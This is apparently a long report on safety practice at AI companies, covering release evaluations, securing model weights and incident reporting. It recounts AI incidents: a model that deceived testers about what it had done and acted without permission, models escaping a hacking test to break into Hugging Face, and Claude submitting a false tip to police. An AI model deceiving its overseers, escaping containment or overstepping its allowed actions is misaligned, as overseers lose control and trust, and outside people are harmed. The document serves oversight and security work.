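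There is better evidence that evaluations have changed some decisions at OpenAI. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reported in the Wall Street Journal that the company had cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra shortly before its planned launch. In tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission. OpenAI gave up a more capable product because of these results, so the decision was probably not just for show.

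The board committee has acted too. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign concerned with OpenAI's governance, quotes court testimony by the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, that the committee had twice formally requested a delay. Both pieces of evidence come from people inside OpenAI, although Kolter was testifying in court. This evidence corresponds to the two changed decisions in the invented example. To judge the whole process, an outsider would also need to know how many models OpenAI went ahead with after they failed a test.

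In July 2026, during a test of hacking skills, OpenAI's models escaped from their closed environment and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published their own investigations, according to 日本時事新聞. Such investigations can reveal a lot about one test that went wrong, but little about the hundreds of tests that nobody had a reason to investigate.

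Routine checks have only just begun. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that METR and three other organisations would work inside the company to assess its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers the same access as employees, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears to be much more restrictive. Assessors who see only the files they are given might miss an evaluation that somebody left out.

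Outsiders can easily check when a company publishes its evaluation results. In March 2025, Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro and published the model's safety documentation about three weeks later. Outsiders therefore couldn't look at the results before people started using the model, though the delay doesn't show that Google tested it late.

### Warning signs

A company can have all these steps in place and still get little from them. Several patterns in its records are warning signs, though each can have an innocent cause.

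| Warning sign | Possible innocent cause | How to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers rerun a test until the model passes | The first runs crashed | Keep every run, and separate crashes from failures |
| Somebody changes the threshold after seeing the score | The test measured the wrong thing | Show the decision-maker the result under both thresholds |
| Waivers are routine | One test is broken | Sort the waivers by reason |
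| Every model passes | The models are safe | Run the suite on a model that is known to misbehave |
| The verdict appears a minute after the results | Somebody had already read a draft | Check whether anyone opened the transcripts |

Rerunning evaluations is dangerous because results vary by chance. Suppose an unsafe model passes a test one time in five. If its engineer runs the test five times and reports the best result, the model has a 67% chance of passing. She may not feel she is cheating, since she can always find some small fault in a run that went badly. The company should decide in advance how many runs to do and how to combine the results.

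A company should change a threshold that is wrong, but it will be most tempted to change one when an important model has just failed. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was revising its framework after its Astra model came close to the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. The timing could have looked suspicious, but two weeks later OpenAI's *Path to Astra* placed the model at that level, which meant that it needed stronger safeguards. If a company has to change a threshold during a review, somebody outside the release team should approve the change, and the old threshold should apply to the current model unless the test was clearly faulty.

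Waivers are the easiest sign to count. Suppose 30 of the 120 models went ahead with one. If 24 of those waivers mention the same crashing test, an engineer can remove most of the problem by repairing it. If 24 give the launch date as the reason, managers are overruling a gate that works as designed, and they should either allow more time before launches or admit that the test is optional.

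## Securing how engineers handle model weights

A release gate can stop an untested model because every release goes through the same tool. Weights are harder to control because engineers save, load and move them all week with almost nobody watching. Handling them securely involves at least five tasks, each with a tempting shortcut.

| Act | Careless shortcut | Why it tempts a busy researcher |
|---|---|---|
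| Loading a file from someone else | Opening it without checking who made it | She wants the result today, and thousands of people have already downloaded the file |
| Storing checkpoints (copies saved during training) | Saving them in her own folder | Her space in the approved store is full |
| Copying weights between machines | Leaving an extra copy wherever a processor was free | The experiment can run tonight instead of on Thursday |
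| Granting access | Giving it to the whole team | She makes one request instead of eight |
| Removing access | Leaving it in place | Nobody complains about access they don't use |

Engineers don't have to remember to give up access if it ends after 30 days unless they renew it. Of these practices, the choice of file format has the best public record, because anyone can see which formats developers use when they share models.

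### Why opening a model file can run code

Python, the main programming language for machine learning, has a built-in tool called pickle for saving objects. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding the object, which Python carries out when somebody opens the file. Most are harmless, such as creating an empty list. Others tell Python to fetch a function by name and run it. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) explains that this lets pickle save almost any Python object. But whoever wrote the file chose the function, which could delete files or steal passwords from whoever opens it.

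Safetensors, a format from the model-sharing company Hugging Face, has no such instructions. The file starts with a list of the names and types of the arrays in it, and the rest is numbers. It can't store the model's architecture, so the engineer needs the code for that separately. A safetensors file is as easy to steal as any other, but the format protects weights indirectly by keeping a stranger's code off a machine that has access to them.

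The danger can come from a colleague too. In *BC-Breaking Change*, a post about PyTorch, the most widely used software for building such models, the developer mikaylagawarecki cited an intern at ByteDance who attacked the company's training runs by hiding code in checkpoints.

### From an available option to a default

Developers moved towards safer files in several steps, each of which asked something different of them.

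| Date | Change | What a developer had to do |
|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | Hugging Face releases safetensors | Hear about it and switch |
| Late 2022 | Hugging Face's converter offers owners a safetensors copy of their model | Accept the offer |
| Late 2022 | PyTorch adds a restricted way of loading pickle files, `weights_only` | Ask for it every time |
| November 2023 | Hugging Face's Transformers library starts saving in safetensors by default | Nothing |
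| January 2025 | PyTorch 2.6 makes `weights_only` the default for its loading function, `torch.load` | Nothing, unless the file no longer loads |

*An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (Casey, Damian and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,032 model repositories that were older than safetensors but still active in 2024. In 95.7% of the repositories that added a safetensors file, the owner had accepted one from the converter rather than doing the conversion themselves.

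Most didn't accept the offer either. Of more than 43,000 offers, owners merged 13.9% and left 83.5% open. Anyone can ask the converter to process any public model, so many owners had never requested a new file and may not have noticed the offer, which makes the low merge rate weak evidence of resistance. Hugging Face's own staff merged 93% of theirs. In the few offers that people discussed at length, the main worry was whether the converted model still worked, and some people reported files that were corrupt or wouldn't load. One developer liked safetensors mainly because it loaded faster.

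Accepting the new file seldom removed the risk, because 98.7% of the repositories also kept the old one. A company that converts its checkpoints should test the new files and then delete the old ones, or engineers will keep loading whichever files their scripts already use.

The change to `torch.load` reached people who had never heard of safetensors. When loading a file, PyTorch now blocks any function that isn't on a short approved list. Files that contain only plain arrays of numbers load as before. Files that need an unapproved function fail with a message that explains how to approve it. PyTorch's developers had shown a warning since version 2.4 and made the change in test versions before the stable release.

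Kellas and colleagues found that 15.4% of 1,426 popular repositories offering only pickle files had at least one model that the restricted loader would reject. Some maintainers of other libraries responded to complaints by turning the restriction off for all their users, who may not know it is gone. The loader also had a serious flaw until version 2.10.0, according to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2286* (2026). Before an AI company introduces a strict default, it should count how many of its own files would fail and fix them.

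### How much pickle remains

In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues found pickle files in 44.9% of Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month. In *DITTO*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2026) found them in only 9.3% of a similar group limited to repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. Developers have largely stopped using pickle for popular new models, but many of the old files are still there.

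This pattern fits the idea that a default changes what people do next but not what they have already done. But nobody ran an experiment, and safetensors also spread because it is fast and other developers were using it. Pyrastra's *PyTorch 2.10 Is Out, Safetensors Joined the Foundation* tells users of Hugging Face's main libraries that they probably don't need to change anything, because those libraries already save in the new format.

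The remaining pickle users include OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM, and one recent pickle model has 7.2 million downloads a month. Kellas and colleagues attribute pickle's persistence to developers' familiarity with PyTorch and to problems converting models between formats. Some image-recognition models also depend on custom parts that a restricted loader rejects.

Hugging Face scans pickle files for suspicious functions, but in tests by Qin and colleagues, the scanner it uses wrongly flagged 177 of 706 harmless models. With that many false alarms, engineers would soon ignore the warnings, so it makes more sense for a company to stop using pickle for its own files than to scan them.

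### Compulsory two-factor login

A company can also make a precaution compulsory. Two large developer sites did this with two-factor login, which requires a password and a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone.

GitHub, where developers store and share code, began requiring two-factor authentication (2FA) on 13 March 2023, according to its announcement, *Raising the bar for software security* (2023). It contacted contributors in stages, starting with those whose accounts could do the most damage. GitHub's *Securing millions of developers through 2FA* (2024) reports that nearly 95% of contributors who received the requirement in 2023 complied.

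When GitHub rolled out two-factor login, requests for help with it fell by a third, although the company had expected to need more support staff. In IT Brew's *GitHub convinced 95% of code contributors to opt into 2FA* (2024), GitHub's security chief credited the gradual rollout, regular reminders and an easier way to recover an account. GitHub also asked users to check their set-up after 28 days, which it says helped 25% of them correct a mistake or replace a lost device before they lost access to their accounts. These are the company's own figures, and they don't show how many of the 5% who didn't opt in stopped contributing.

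The Python Package Index (PyPI), from which programmers download Python software, met more resistance when it announced in July 2022 that it would require two-factor authentication for its most downloaded 1% of projects. It offered their maintainers free security keys. PyPI (2023) described the reactions as mixed, and some people decided to distribute their code elsewhere. TechTarget's *PyPI phishing renews call for mandatory 2FA, package signing* reports complaints that such rules would make developers less productive. One maintainer deleted his package and uploaded it again to remove its "critical" label. According to Talk Python, this broke software that relied on older versions, which PyPI had to restore.

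PyPI (2024) extended its two-factor login rule to all users on 1 January 2024. By August, only 16% of accounts (about 140,000 of 850,000) had two-factor login, but most of the others were dormant. Mike (2024) reported in *Safety & Security Engineer* that the figure was about 80% among people who had logged in since January. The remaining 20% couldn't do anything on the site until they enrolled, and nobody has published how many gave up. An AI company should count the engineers who used weights this month rather than every account it has ever created.

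By the end of 2025, more than 52% of PyPI's active users had phishing-resistant two-factor login (PyPI, 2025). Some of the extra work fell on the people who help users back into their accounts. In *Dispatch from PyPI Land*, Maria (2026) writes that account recovery requests were four months behind when she became the site's first support specialist in July 2024. She and her colleagues resolved 2,221 of them in 2025, and the first response now takes about a day and a half. Some of the backlog may not have come from the new two-factor rule, but one locked-out user explained in a forum discussion, *PyPI account recovery process triaging on halt*, that the backup of his recovery codes was corrupt.

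Both sites got most active users to comply because anyone who wanted to keep publishing had to. They differed in how well they had prepared to help users who got stuck. An engineer who loses her security key the night before a launch needs help within minutes, at any hour, or she will be tempted to borrow a colleague's login.

### Blocking leaked credentials

Often only a password or access key keeps an outsider from a company's weights, and programmers sometimes leave these credentials in code. GitHub can recognise many of them and stop the code before it leaves the programmer's machine. The programmer then removes the credential, or declares it safe and continues. GitHub let all users opt in to this check from August 2023, and GitHub's *Keeping secrets out of public repositories* (February 2024) announced that it would be on by default for public code.

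The default has blocked millions of credentials since then, but GitHub still counted more than 39 million leaks in 2024. It attributed them partly to accidents and partly to developers sharing credentials in whatever way was convenient. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) found 28.6 million new leaks in public code in 2025, 34% more than the year before. GitGuardian, which sells tools against such leaks, counts them differently from GitHub, so its lower total doesn't mean that leaks fell. The amount of public code rose by 43%, so leaks grew more slowly than code. But these figures don't show how many leaks there would have been without the default.

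Programmers override blocks for several reasons. *Why secret detection tools are not enough* (Rahman, Imtiaz and colleagues, 2022) examines a software company with more than 1,000 developers, where a similar tool checked nearly all new code. Developers judged half of the warnings to be false alarms. They also overrode genuine warnings because they were short of time, the project would never reach customers, or they thought the risk was low. Some developers who tried early versions of the study's survey were nervous that the company would blame them, so the researchers made the final version anonymous.

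That company runs a second search later for anything developers let through by mistake, and Rahman and colleagues recommend this to others. An AI company could do the same for weights by searching its storage every night for copies outside the approved store. It could also record how often and why engineers override a block, much as GitHub's *Enhanced push protection features for developers and organizations* describes for credentials.

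### What frontier developers have published

Leading AI companies face better-equipped thieves than most software firms do. Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, in a 2024 report for the research organisation RAND, defined five security levels according to the attackers a company could probably stop.

| Level | Attackers |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals who look for easy targets |
| SL3 | Organised criminals, and insiders |
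| SL4 | Leading state hackers in their ordinary operations |
| SL5 | The same hackers when the theft is a top priority |

A RAND report identifies 38 distinct ways of attacking model weights, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, a security company that worked on the report. Several of RAND's recommendations concern engineers' daily work, such as keeping all copies of the weights on a few closely monitored systems and letting fewer people access them.

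Later work has given more attention to how such security can reduce productivity. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, the first version of a standard for the highest level, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (May 2026) argued that standards for AI data centres should be "productivity-optimised". The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* also treats maintaining productivity as part of the problem.

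RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the levels from weights to the methods a company uses to build its models. An employee can reveal those methods in a short conversation or by leaving a screen visible, so protecting them depends even more on what staff do.

In May 2025, Anthropic announced more than 100 security controls for its most capable models. One requires two people to authorise access to weights, and another limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold them. Because weights are very large, the limit slows a thief much more than an ordinary user. At ten megabytes a second, a terabyte of weights would take about 28 hours to transfer, while a report would take a moment. The limit would also delay engineers with a good reason to move weights out, so they need a fast route between approved systems.

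Most AI companies publish little about how they secure model weights. In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made voluntary promises to the White House, including one to protect unreleased weights. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked for evidence that the companies had kept these promises in documents they had published by the end of 2024. For weight security, they gave each company one point each for describing its security practices, having a programme to detect insider threats, and limiting access to staff who need it. The average score was 17%, or about eight of 48 possible points between them, and 11 companies got none. The average across all eight promises was 53%.

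A zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence, so a company that scored zero may still have good security. The companies hadn't promised to publish their measures, and some may keep them secret to avoid helping attackers. Some of the 16 companies develop few models of their own. The scores are nearly two years old, and Anthropic's announcement came after the cut-off.

Even a perfect score would not show how engineers handle weights day to day. A company can require two approvals while the second person approves every request without reading it. Outsiders can't see how many private copies of the weights exist, or how many engineers still have access from a project they have left. A company could publish some of this information without helping a thief, such as the share of departing employees who lost their access within a day, or it could let an outside assessor check the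 logs.

### What a slow approval costs

Companies seldom measure how much of engineers' time security takes, though that time determines how tempting shortcuts are. Security can also save time. GitHub's *Push protection is generally available and free for all public repositories* (2023) estimates that blocking 17,000 possible leaks saved developers 95,000 hours of cleanup, about five and a half hours each.

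In an invented example, a team of 40 engineers needs to load weights for debugging 120 times a week, and one person has to approve each request. The engineer loses 20 minutes of work waiting for approval, and the approver spends five minutes on the request. In 12 of the 120 cases, an engineer avoids the wait by using a private copy that somebody made earlier.

The company considers two changes. It could require a second approver, which would raise the total time spent on each request from 25 minutes to 45. Or it could build a closed workspace where engineers can debug the weights but can't copy them out. Access would be automatic and take two minutes, and only the ten requests a week that involve moving weights elsewhere would need two approvers.

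Suppose one approved use carries one unit of risk, or half a unit if two people check it, and using a private copy carries 20 units.

| | One approver | Two approvers | Closed workspace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved uses a week | 108 | 102 | 118 |
| Uses of private copies | 12 | 18 | 2 |
| Working time lost | 45 hours | 77 hours | 11 hours |
| Units of risk | 348 | 411 | 153 |

Requiring a second approver halves the risk of each approved use but still makes the team less safe, because six more engineers a week turn to private copies. The stricter rule would reduce the total risk only if engineers used private copies no more than 14 times a week. The starting point is 12 uses a week, so three more are enough to cancel the benefit.

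The workspace saves 34 hours a week compared with the present rule. If it took 600 hours to build, it would save that much time in about 18 weeks, not counting any reduction in risk.

The stricter rule can be better under different assumptions. If engineers had no private copies and couldn't make any, a second approver would slow them down but wouldn't lead them to take shortcuts. A second approver also makes sense for rare and dangerous requests, such as moving a complete set of weights to another company's data centre, where a day's delay matters little. That is why the workspace in the example keeps two approvers for the ten exports.

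A real company would have to replace the invented numbers with its own. Its request system already records how long approvals take. The slowest tenth of approvals matter more than the average, because an engineer who once waited until the next morning will remember it when she decides whether to keep a private copy. Nightly searches of storage show how many private copies exist. Lost working time is harder to measure, since people do other things while they wait, but the company can ask a few engineers to record for a week when they stop a task and when they resume it.

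The company can then try the faster route with half of its teams. If those teams stop making private copies and the others don't, the company has good reason to build the workspace for everyone and delete the old copies. If those teams keep making copies, waiting probably wasn't the main cause, and somebody should ask the engineers what the approved route still can't do.

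## Getting incidents and near misses reported

An engineer who finds a forgotten copy of model weights on a shared machine can delete it in a minute and tell nobody. The company then doesn't learn how the copy got there, and the script that made it may make another. Of the three practices, reporting benefits the engineer least, and it may embarrass her or a colleague.

### Where reports get lost

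Suppose an engineer is searching a log for the cause of a crash and sees that an agent tried three passwords on the login page of a real company. Her report can fail at any of these stages:

| Stage | What stops it | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | She assumes the page is part of the simulation | Real examples of near misses, and automated searches |
| Deciding that it counts | The passwords didn't work, so it seems trivial | A short list of events that always count |
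| Writing it down | The form has 30 fields, and she still has a crash to fix | A form that takes two minutes |
| Sending it | She set up the network herself and fears blame | Written protection, and a recipient outside her management line |
| Correcting the cause | The report sits in a queue | A named person and a date |
| Reporting the next one | She never heard what happened to the last one | A reply within days |

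If 70% of events get through each of the first five stages, only about 17% lead to a correction. Making one stage perfect would raise the share to 24%. So a company that introduces a shorter form and sees little change may have fixed a real problem while four others remained.

### Why American pilots report to NASA

In October 1974, a United Airlines crew approaching Washington misunderstood the landing procedure, descended too early and narrowly missed a mountain. The pilots told their company, but according to NASA (2021) there was no mechanism for sharing the warning with other airlines. In December, the crew of TWA Flight 514 made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

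In May 1975, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a programme that asked pilots to report their own mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. Less than a year later, NASA took over the reports and the programme became the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). FAA Safety Briefing (2010), the regulator's magazine, explained that NASA was chosen because it does aviation research but can't punish pilots.

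According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts with experience as pilots, controllers or mechanics read a report within five working days and may phone the person who sent it. They then remove the strip with her name and return it to her as proof that she reported, delete anything else that could identify her, and destroy the original. Because the system is confidential but not anonymous, analysts can ask questions before they remove the name.

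The protection from penalties is limited. The FAA can still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it won't fine her or suspend her licence if she broke it unintentionally, the case didn't involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence, the FAA hasn't found her in violation during the previous five years, and she sent the report within ten days of the violation or of the date when she should have noticed it. The FAA has also promised not to ask NASA for reports to use in enforcement, although the programme doesn't cover accidents or crimes.

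These terms give a pilot who has made a mistake a selfish reason to report it promptly. Some pilots probably file reports mainly to protect themselves, but those reports can still describe real hazards.

ASRS received about 400 reports a month in its early days and 8,841 a month in 2023, for a total of 106,087 that year. Pilots' growing trust in the system may explain some of the increase, but air traffic also grew and reporting moved online. The number of reports is a poor measure of danger. It fell by 39% between 2019 and 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet. *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)*, a reference article, warns against statistical claims based only on the number of reports.

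NASA can't order anyone to fix a hazard, so it sends alerts to those who can. It had issued 7,436 by the end of 2023, about one for every 278 reports. One was about a waypoint near Chicago where two official charts gave different directions for planes to circle, and the FAA arranged to correct them. Nobody has run a trial of ASRS, and flying became safer for many reasons during the same decades, so its contribution is unknown.

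### What hospitals miss

Hospitals have reporting systems too, and researchers can check what those systems miss by reading patients' records. In 2012, inspectors at the US Department of Health and Human Services reported that staff had recorded only about 14% of the events that harmed a sample of older patients in these systems. Hospital managers told the inspectors that staff hadn't seen 62% of the events as something to report. Another 25% were of a kind that staff usually reported but hadn't this time.

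David Classen and colleagues (2011) reported an even larger gap after examining 795 patient records from three American hospitals. A structured search found 354 harmful events, while the hospitals' voluntary reporting systems had recorded four.

In a 2006 survey of Australian doctors and nurses, Sue Evans and colleagues found that nearly all knew their hospital had a reporting system. About 60% named lack of feedback as a barrier to reporting, making it the most common answer. They said they usually reported falls, whose effects are immediate, but often didn't report near misses.

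Evans and colleagues then tried to remove several barriers together. They gave some hospital units a shorter form, other ways to report, training and better feedback, and compared them with units that did not get these changes. Reports rose by about 60 for every 10,000 days that patients spent in bed. The researchers didn't assign the units at random, and because they made the changes together, they couldn't tell which ones mattered. Still, the study is some of the best evidence that a company can increase reporting by making it easier and responding to the people who report.

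Engineers have one advantage over nurses, because their systems record almost everything an agent does. But a log helps only if someone recognises the incidents in it, and failure to recognise incidents was also the main problem in hospitals.

### More errors on better-led wards

In 1996, Amy Edmondson published a study of medication errors in eight hospital units. She expected the best-led teams to make the fewest errors. Investigators counted the errors over six months from patients' charts and what staff told them. Nurses separately answered a survey about their manager and colleagues.

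The units with better managers and better working relationships had more detected errors. Edmondson suspected that their staff were more willing to talk about mistakes. She sent in an observer who knew neither the error counts nor the survey results, and his ranking of the units by openness closely matched their ranking by detected errors.

The study covered only eight units, and it can't rule out that the well-led ones treated patients who needed more complicated drugs. It also couldn't measure undetected errors, so it doesn't show that the well-led units were safer. It does show that a manager who ranks teams by reported errors could end up punishing the most honest one.

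### Blameless reviews and the "just culture" reply

Software companies often investigate failures with a blameless review. Everyone involved explains what they saw, what they did and why it made sense at the time, and the company promises not to punish them for it. John Allspaw described the practice at the online marketplace Etsy in 2012, and Google's 2016 guide to running large systems recommends it.

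A failure at GitLab, a company that stores programmers' code, illustrates the reasoning. In January 2017, an engineer who was trying to repair a database late at night deleted the data on the wrong server. In its published review, GitLab also asked why the data was so hard to restore. It found that the regular backups had been failing, a problem that firing the engineer wouldn't have fixed, and that nobody had noticed because the mail system had rejected the warning emails.

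Critics object that such reviews weaken accountability. If nobody faces consequences, a careless engineer has less reason to take care, and her colleagues may resent fixing her mistakes. People outside the company who were harmed may also be dissatisfied if told only that "the process failed."

Supporters of a "just culture" reply that a company can protect people who make honest mistakes without protecting every kind of conduct. David Marx wrote a guide to the idea for hospital managers in 2001, and his later work distinguishes three kinds of conduct.

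| Conduct | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Human error | She types the name of the live network instead of the test network | Support her, and change the tool so that the two are hard to confuse |
| At-risk behaviour | She skips the network check, as her whole team has done for months | Coach the team, and find out why the check is so tempting to skip |
| Recklessness | She turns off the monitor because it keeps stopping her agent from breaking in | Discipline her |

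ASRS similarly waives penalties for accidental violations but not for deliberate ones. One way to classify a case is to ask whether a competent colleague might have done the same in that situation. If so, punishing the person who did it will do little to stop someone else from doing the same.

Somebody has to decide which row a case belongs in, and that decision can be biased because people judge the same act more harshly when it ends badly. Robert Caplan and colleagues showed this in 1991 by asking 112 anaesthetists to rate the care in a set of real cases. When the researchers changed the description of the patient's injury from temporary to permanent, the share of ratings that called the care appropriate fell by 31 percentage points. A company can reduce this bias by having reviewers classify the engineer's conduct before they learn what damage it did.

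A blameless review can also be strict about repairs. It can make a named manager responsible for getting the tool changed by a certain date without holding anyone responsible for typing the wrong name. Most of the evidence for such reviews comes from engineers who like them, so it is hard to say how much they increase reporting.

### What the law requires of AI companies

Two American states have set deadlines for AI developers to report what they call critical safety incidents.

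| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Deadline once the company knows | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Its own rules, mainly for staff who work on the risk of such incidents | None of its own; the state's general labour law applies |

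SB 53 bars companies from punishing covered employees who report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe to the authorities or to someone inside the company with the power to investigate. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous reporting channel and monthly updates on the investigation. An engineer who builds data pipelines may not be covered, although California's general whistleblower law protects employees who report suspected legal violations. New York's labour law protects workers who report something they reasonably believe is illegal or poses a substantial and specific danger to the public.

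Both acts cover extreme events. California's definition includes losing control of a model when this results in death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. Three wrong passwords on a login page would probably not count. If a company copied the legal definition into its own form, its engineers would have almost nothing to report until something terrible happened.

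Federal officials also want reports. After an Anthropic model under test submitted visa applications, the government's new Super Intelligence Force told companies to report rogue behaviour by their products and correct it immediately (Gold, 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*). According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), the force's leaders warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification", and one of them is to build a reporting system for AI laboratories. They didn't discuss any new laws at their first official meeting.

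Threatening penalties for late reports can make companies report faster, but it can also make them less willing to look for incidents, because they can't be late in reporting something they never discover. The FAA combined its ten-day limit with a waiver, and officials designing a system for AI companies will have to decide whether to offer something similar.

### A false tip to the police

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 was running an automated test in which it invented tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carried them out. It reached a page with a form where Philadelphia's police ask for information about unsolved murders. Claude submitted the form, suggesting that it might have seen somebody near the scene. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, make purchases or submit anything destructive. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a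 False Homicide Tip* (2026), the instructions didn't rule out submitting forms.

Anthropic discovered Claude's false tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 or 8 October, depending on the account. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police found the tip in the website's records, where it was marked as spam and had gone no further.

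About 72 days passed before the company noticed the tip, and nine or ten more before it told the police. A faster reporting form or a braver engineer could have shortened only the second period. The report failed at the first stage, probably because nobody was reading the logs of an automated test on random pages. The second period was also long from the city's point of view. Anthropic says it told the department as soon as its technical review finished, but it could have sent a short warning first and the details later.

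Engineers can't read enough transcripts to notice every incident themselves. After its earlier cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the search flagged. A full-time engineer reading one a minute would need almost 90 years to get through those 9.2 million. The process found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

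However, a search finds only the kinds of event that somebody has specified. An engineer who notices something odd can report a kind of event that nobody had imagined, and the company can then add it to the search. Anthropic's October report on unintended actions, which disclosed the false tip, sorts the behaviour into four categories that engineers and software can now look for.

Anthropic says it notified every government agency involved and briefed the White House. It withheld the organisations' names, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. The company also turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations. A fair review of the false tip would spend little time on whoever wrote the instructions and focus on why no one had tested them on pages with forms, and why no alarm went off when a model sent something to a real website.

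### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Whether engineers report also depends on what they think happens to people who speak up. In October 2026, OpenAI and three safety researchers it had dismissed, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, gave conflicting accounts of why the three had lost their jobs.

In *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, Chan (2026) reports OpenAI's account of the dismissals. The company said an investigation had found that the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". In an earlier statement, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026), the company said the researchers had handled the information outside its established procedures. It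 did not say what the information was.

The researchers denied wrongdoing. Korbak said OpenAI told him he was dismissed over how he communicated with METR, the outside organisation it had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He said that talking to METR was his job. According to the researchers' letter, Balesni took care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes that OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. The researchers also warned in the letter that the way OpenAI communicated about the dismissals had made former colleagues "afraid to speak" (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing*, 2026).

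An outsider would need to know what each researcher shared, what the rules said about it, and how OpenAI had treated other employees who did the same to judge between these accounts. Even a justified dismissal may lead to fewer reports from colleagues, because they see the dismissal but not the evidence for it. A drop in reports therefore wouldn't prove that the dismissal was unjust.

Whichever account is right, companies can prepare for such disputes by writing down what staff may tell an outside evaluator, naming someone to answer questions about doubtful cases within a day, and recording the answers. An engineer who follows the advice can then prove it, and a company that has to punish a real leak can show staff which rule it enforced.

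### A channel in five steps

The channel starts with a list of what to report. It should be short and contain events rather than judgements, because "anything unsafe" leaves the engineer to decide whether three wrong passwords are unsafe. For example:

- A model reaches a real system outside the test, or tries to.
- A model gets round a restriction, whether or not it does any harm.
- Somebody finds weights outside the approved store.
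- A person releases or uses a model without a required test or waiver.
- Something else surprises you, and you would want to know about it if it happened on another team.

The next step is a form that takes two minutes. A button beside the transcript can fill in most of it.

| Field | Example | Who fills it in |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript, model and time | Link to the run, 14:10 today | The software |
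| What happened? | "The agent tried three passwords on a real company's login page" | The engineer |
| Is it still happening? | "No, the run has ended" | The engineer |
| Could it affect anyone outside the company? | "Not sure" | The engineer |

The form has no question about the cause. An engineer who has to explain the cause will wait until she knows it, and by then she may have forgotten to file the report. "Not sure" has to be an acceptable answer for the same reason.

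Third, the company chooses who receives the reports. On the NASA model, this would be a small team with no say in anybody's pay, promotion or discipline. Its members need enough technical knowledge to understand a transcript and should be able to ring the engineer. Airlines also run their own confidential programmes, which Boldmethod describes alongside ASRS, and these are closer to what a company can build. But an internal team still works for the company, so reports about senior managers should have a second route, to a board committee or an outside body.

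The team also has to read new reports every day, including weekends. If it took five working days, as NASA's analysts may, the company could miss New York's 72-hour deadline. Someone on duty should check each report when it arrives to see whether it may create a legal duty and whether anyone outside the company needs to be warned.

Protection comes fourth, and engineers should be able to read it before they need it:

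> If you report an honest mistake, including your own, within five working days of noticing it, the company will not discipline you for it or mention it in your performance review. This protection does not cover crimes, deliberate harm or hiding evidence. If you think somebody has punished you for a report, you can write to the board's safety committee, which will reply within a week.

The company still wants the report on the same day, but the longer limit lets an engineer who hesitated at first report a few days later. It is safer to promise confidentiality than anonymity, because the transcript usually shows whose run it was. Where the law requires an anonymous channel, the company can offer one as well, though it won't be able to ask the people who use it any questions.

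Finally, a person on the team replies to her within two working days, telling her what they have understood and who is dealing with it. Within ten, they tell her what will change, or why nothing will. "We looked, and the page belonged to our test partner" is a good answer. The team can also send everyone a monthly page of cases without names, as NASA does with a newsletter that had more than 33,200 email subscribers in 2023. Engineers then see that reports lead to repairs, and they learn what a near miss looks like.

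No one has tested this combination at an AI company. The shorter form and the replies have the most support, which comes from the Australian hospitals. Support for the choice of recipient and for protecting people who report comes mainly from aviation's long experience. There is better evidence that discipline discourages reporting, since apprentice carpenters described much less reporting on sites that disciplined injured workers.

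### When four reports become twenty

Suppose a company's engineers filed four reports in the quarter before the reporting channel opened and 20 in a later quarter. The rise may only mean that engineers are reporting more of what happens, but a director could easily conclude that the company has become five times as dangerous. The company can estimate how many events occurred in each quarter by comparing the reports with an automated search of its transcripts. This method is called capture-recapture, and biologists use it to count fish. If the search found 20 events in the earlier quarter and engineers had already reported two of them, engineers seem to have reported about one event in ten. Their four reports then suggest about 40 events in total.

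The last three columns show different ways in which the company could have reached 20 reports.

| Invented numbers | Before | Better reporting | More events | Padding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports from engineers | 4 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
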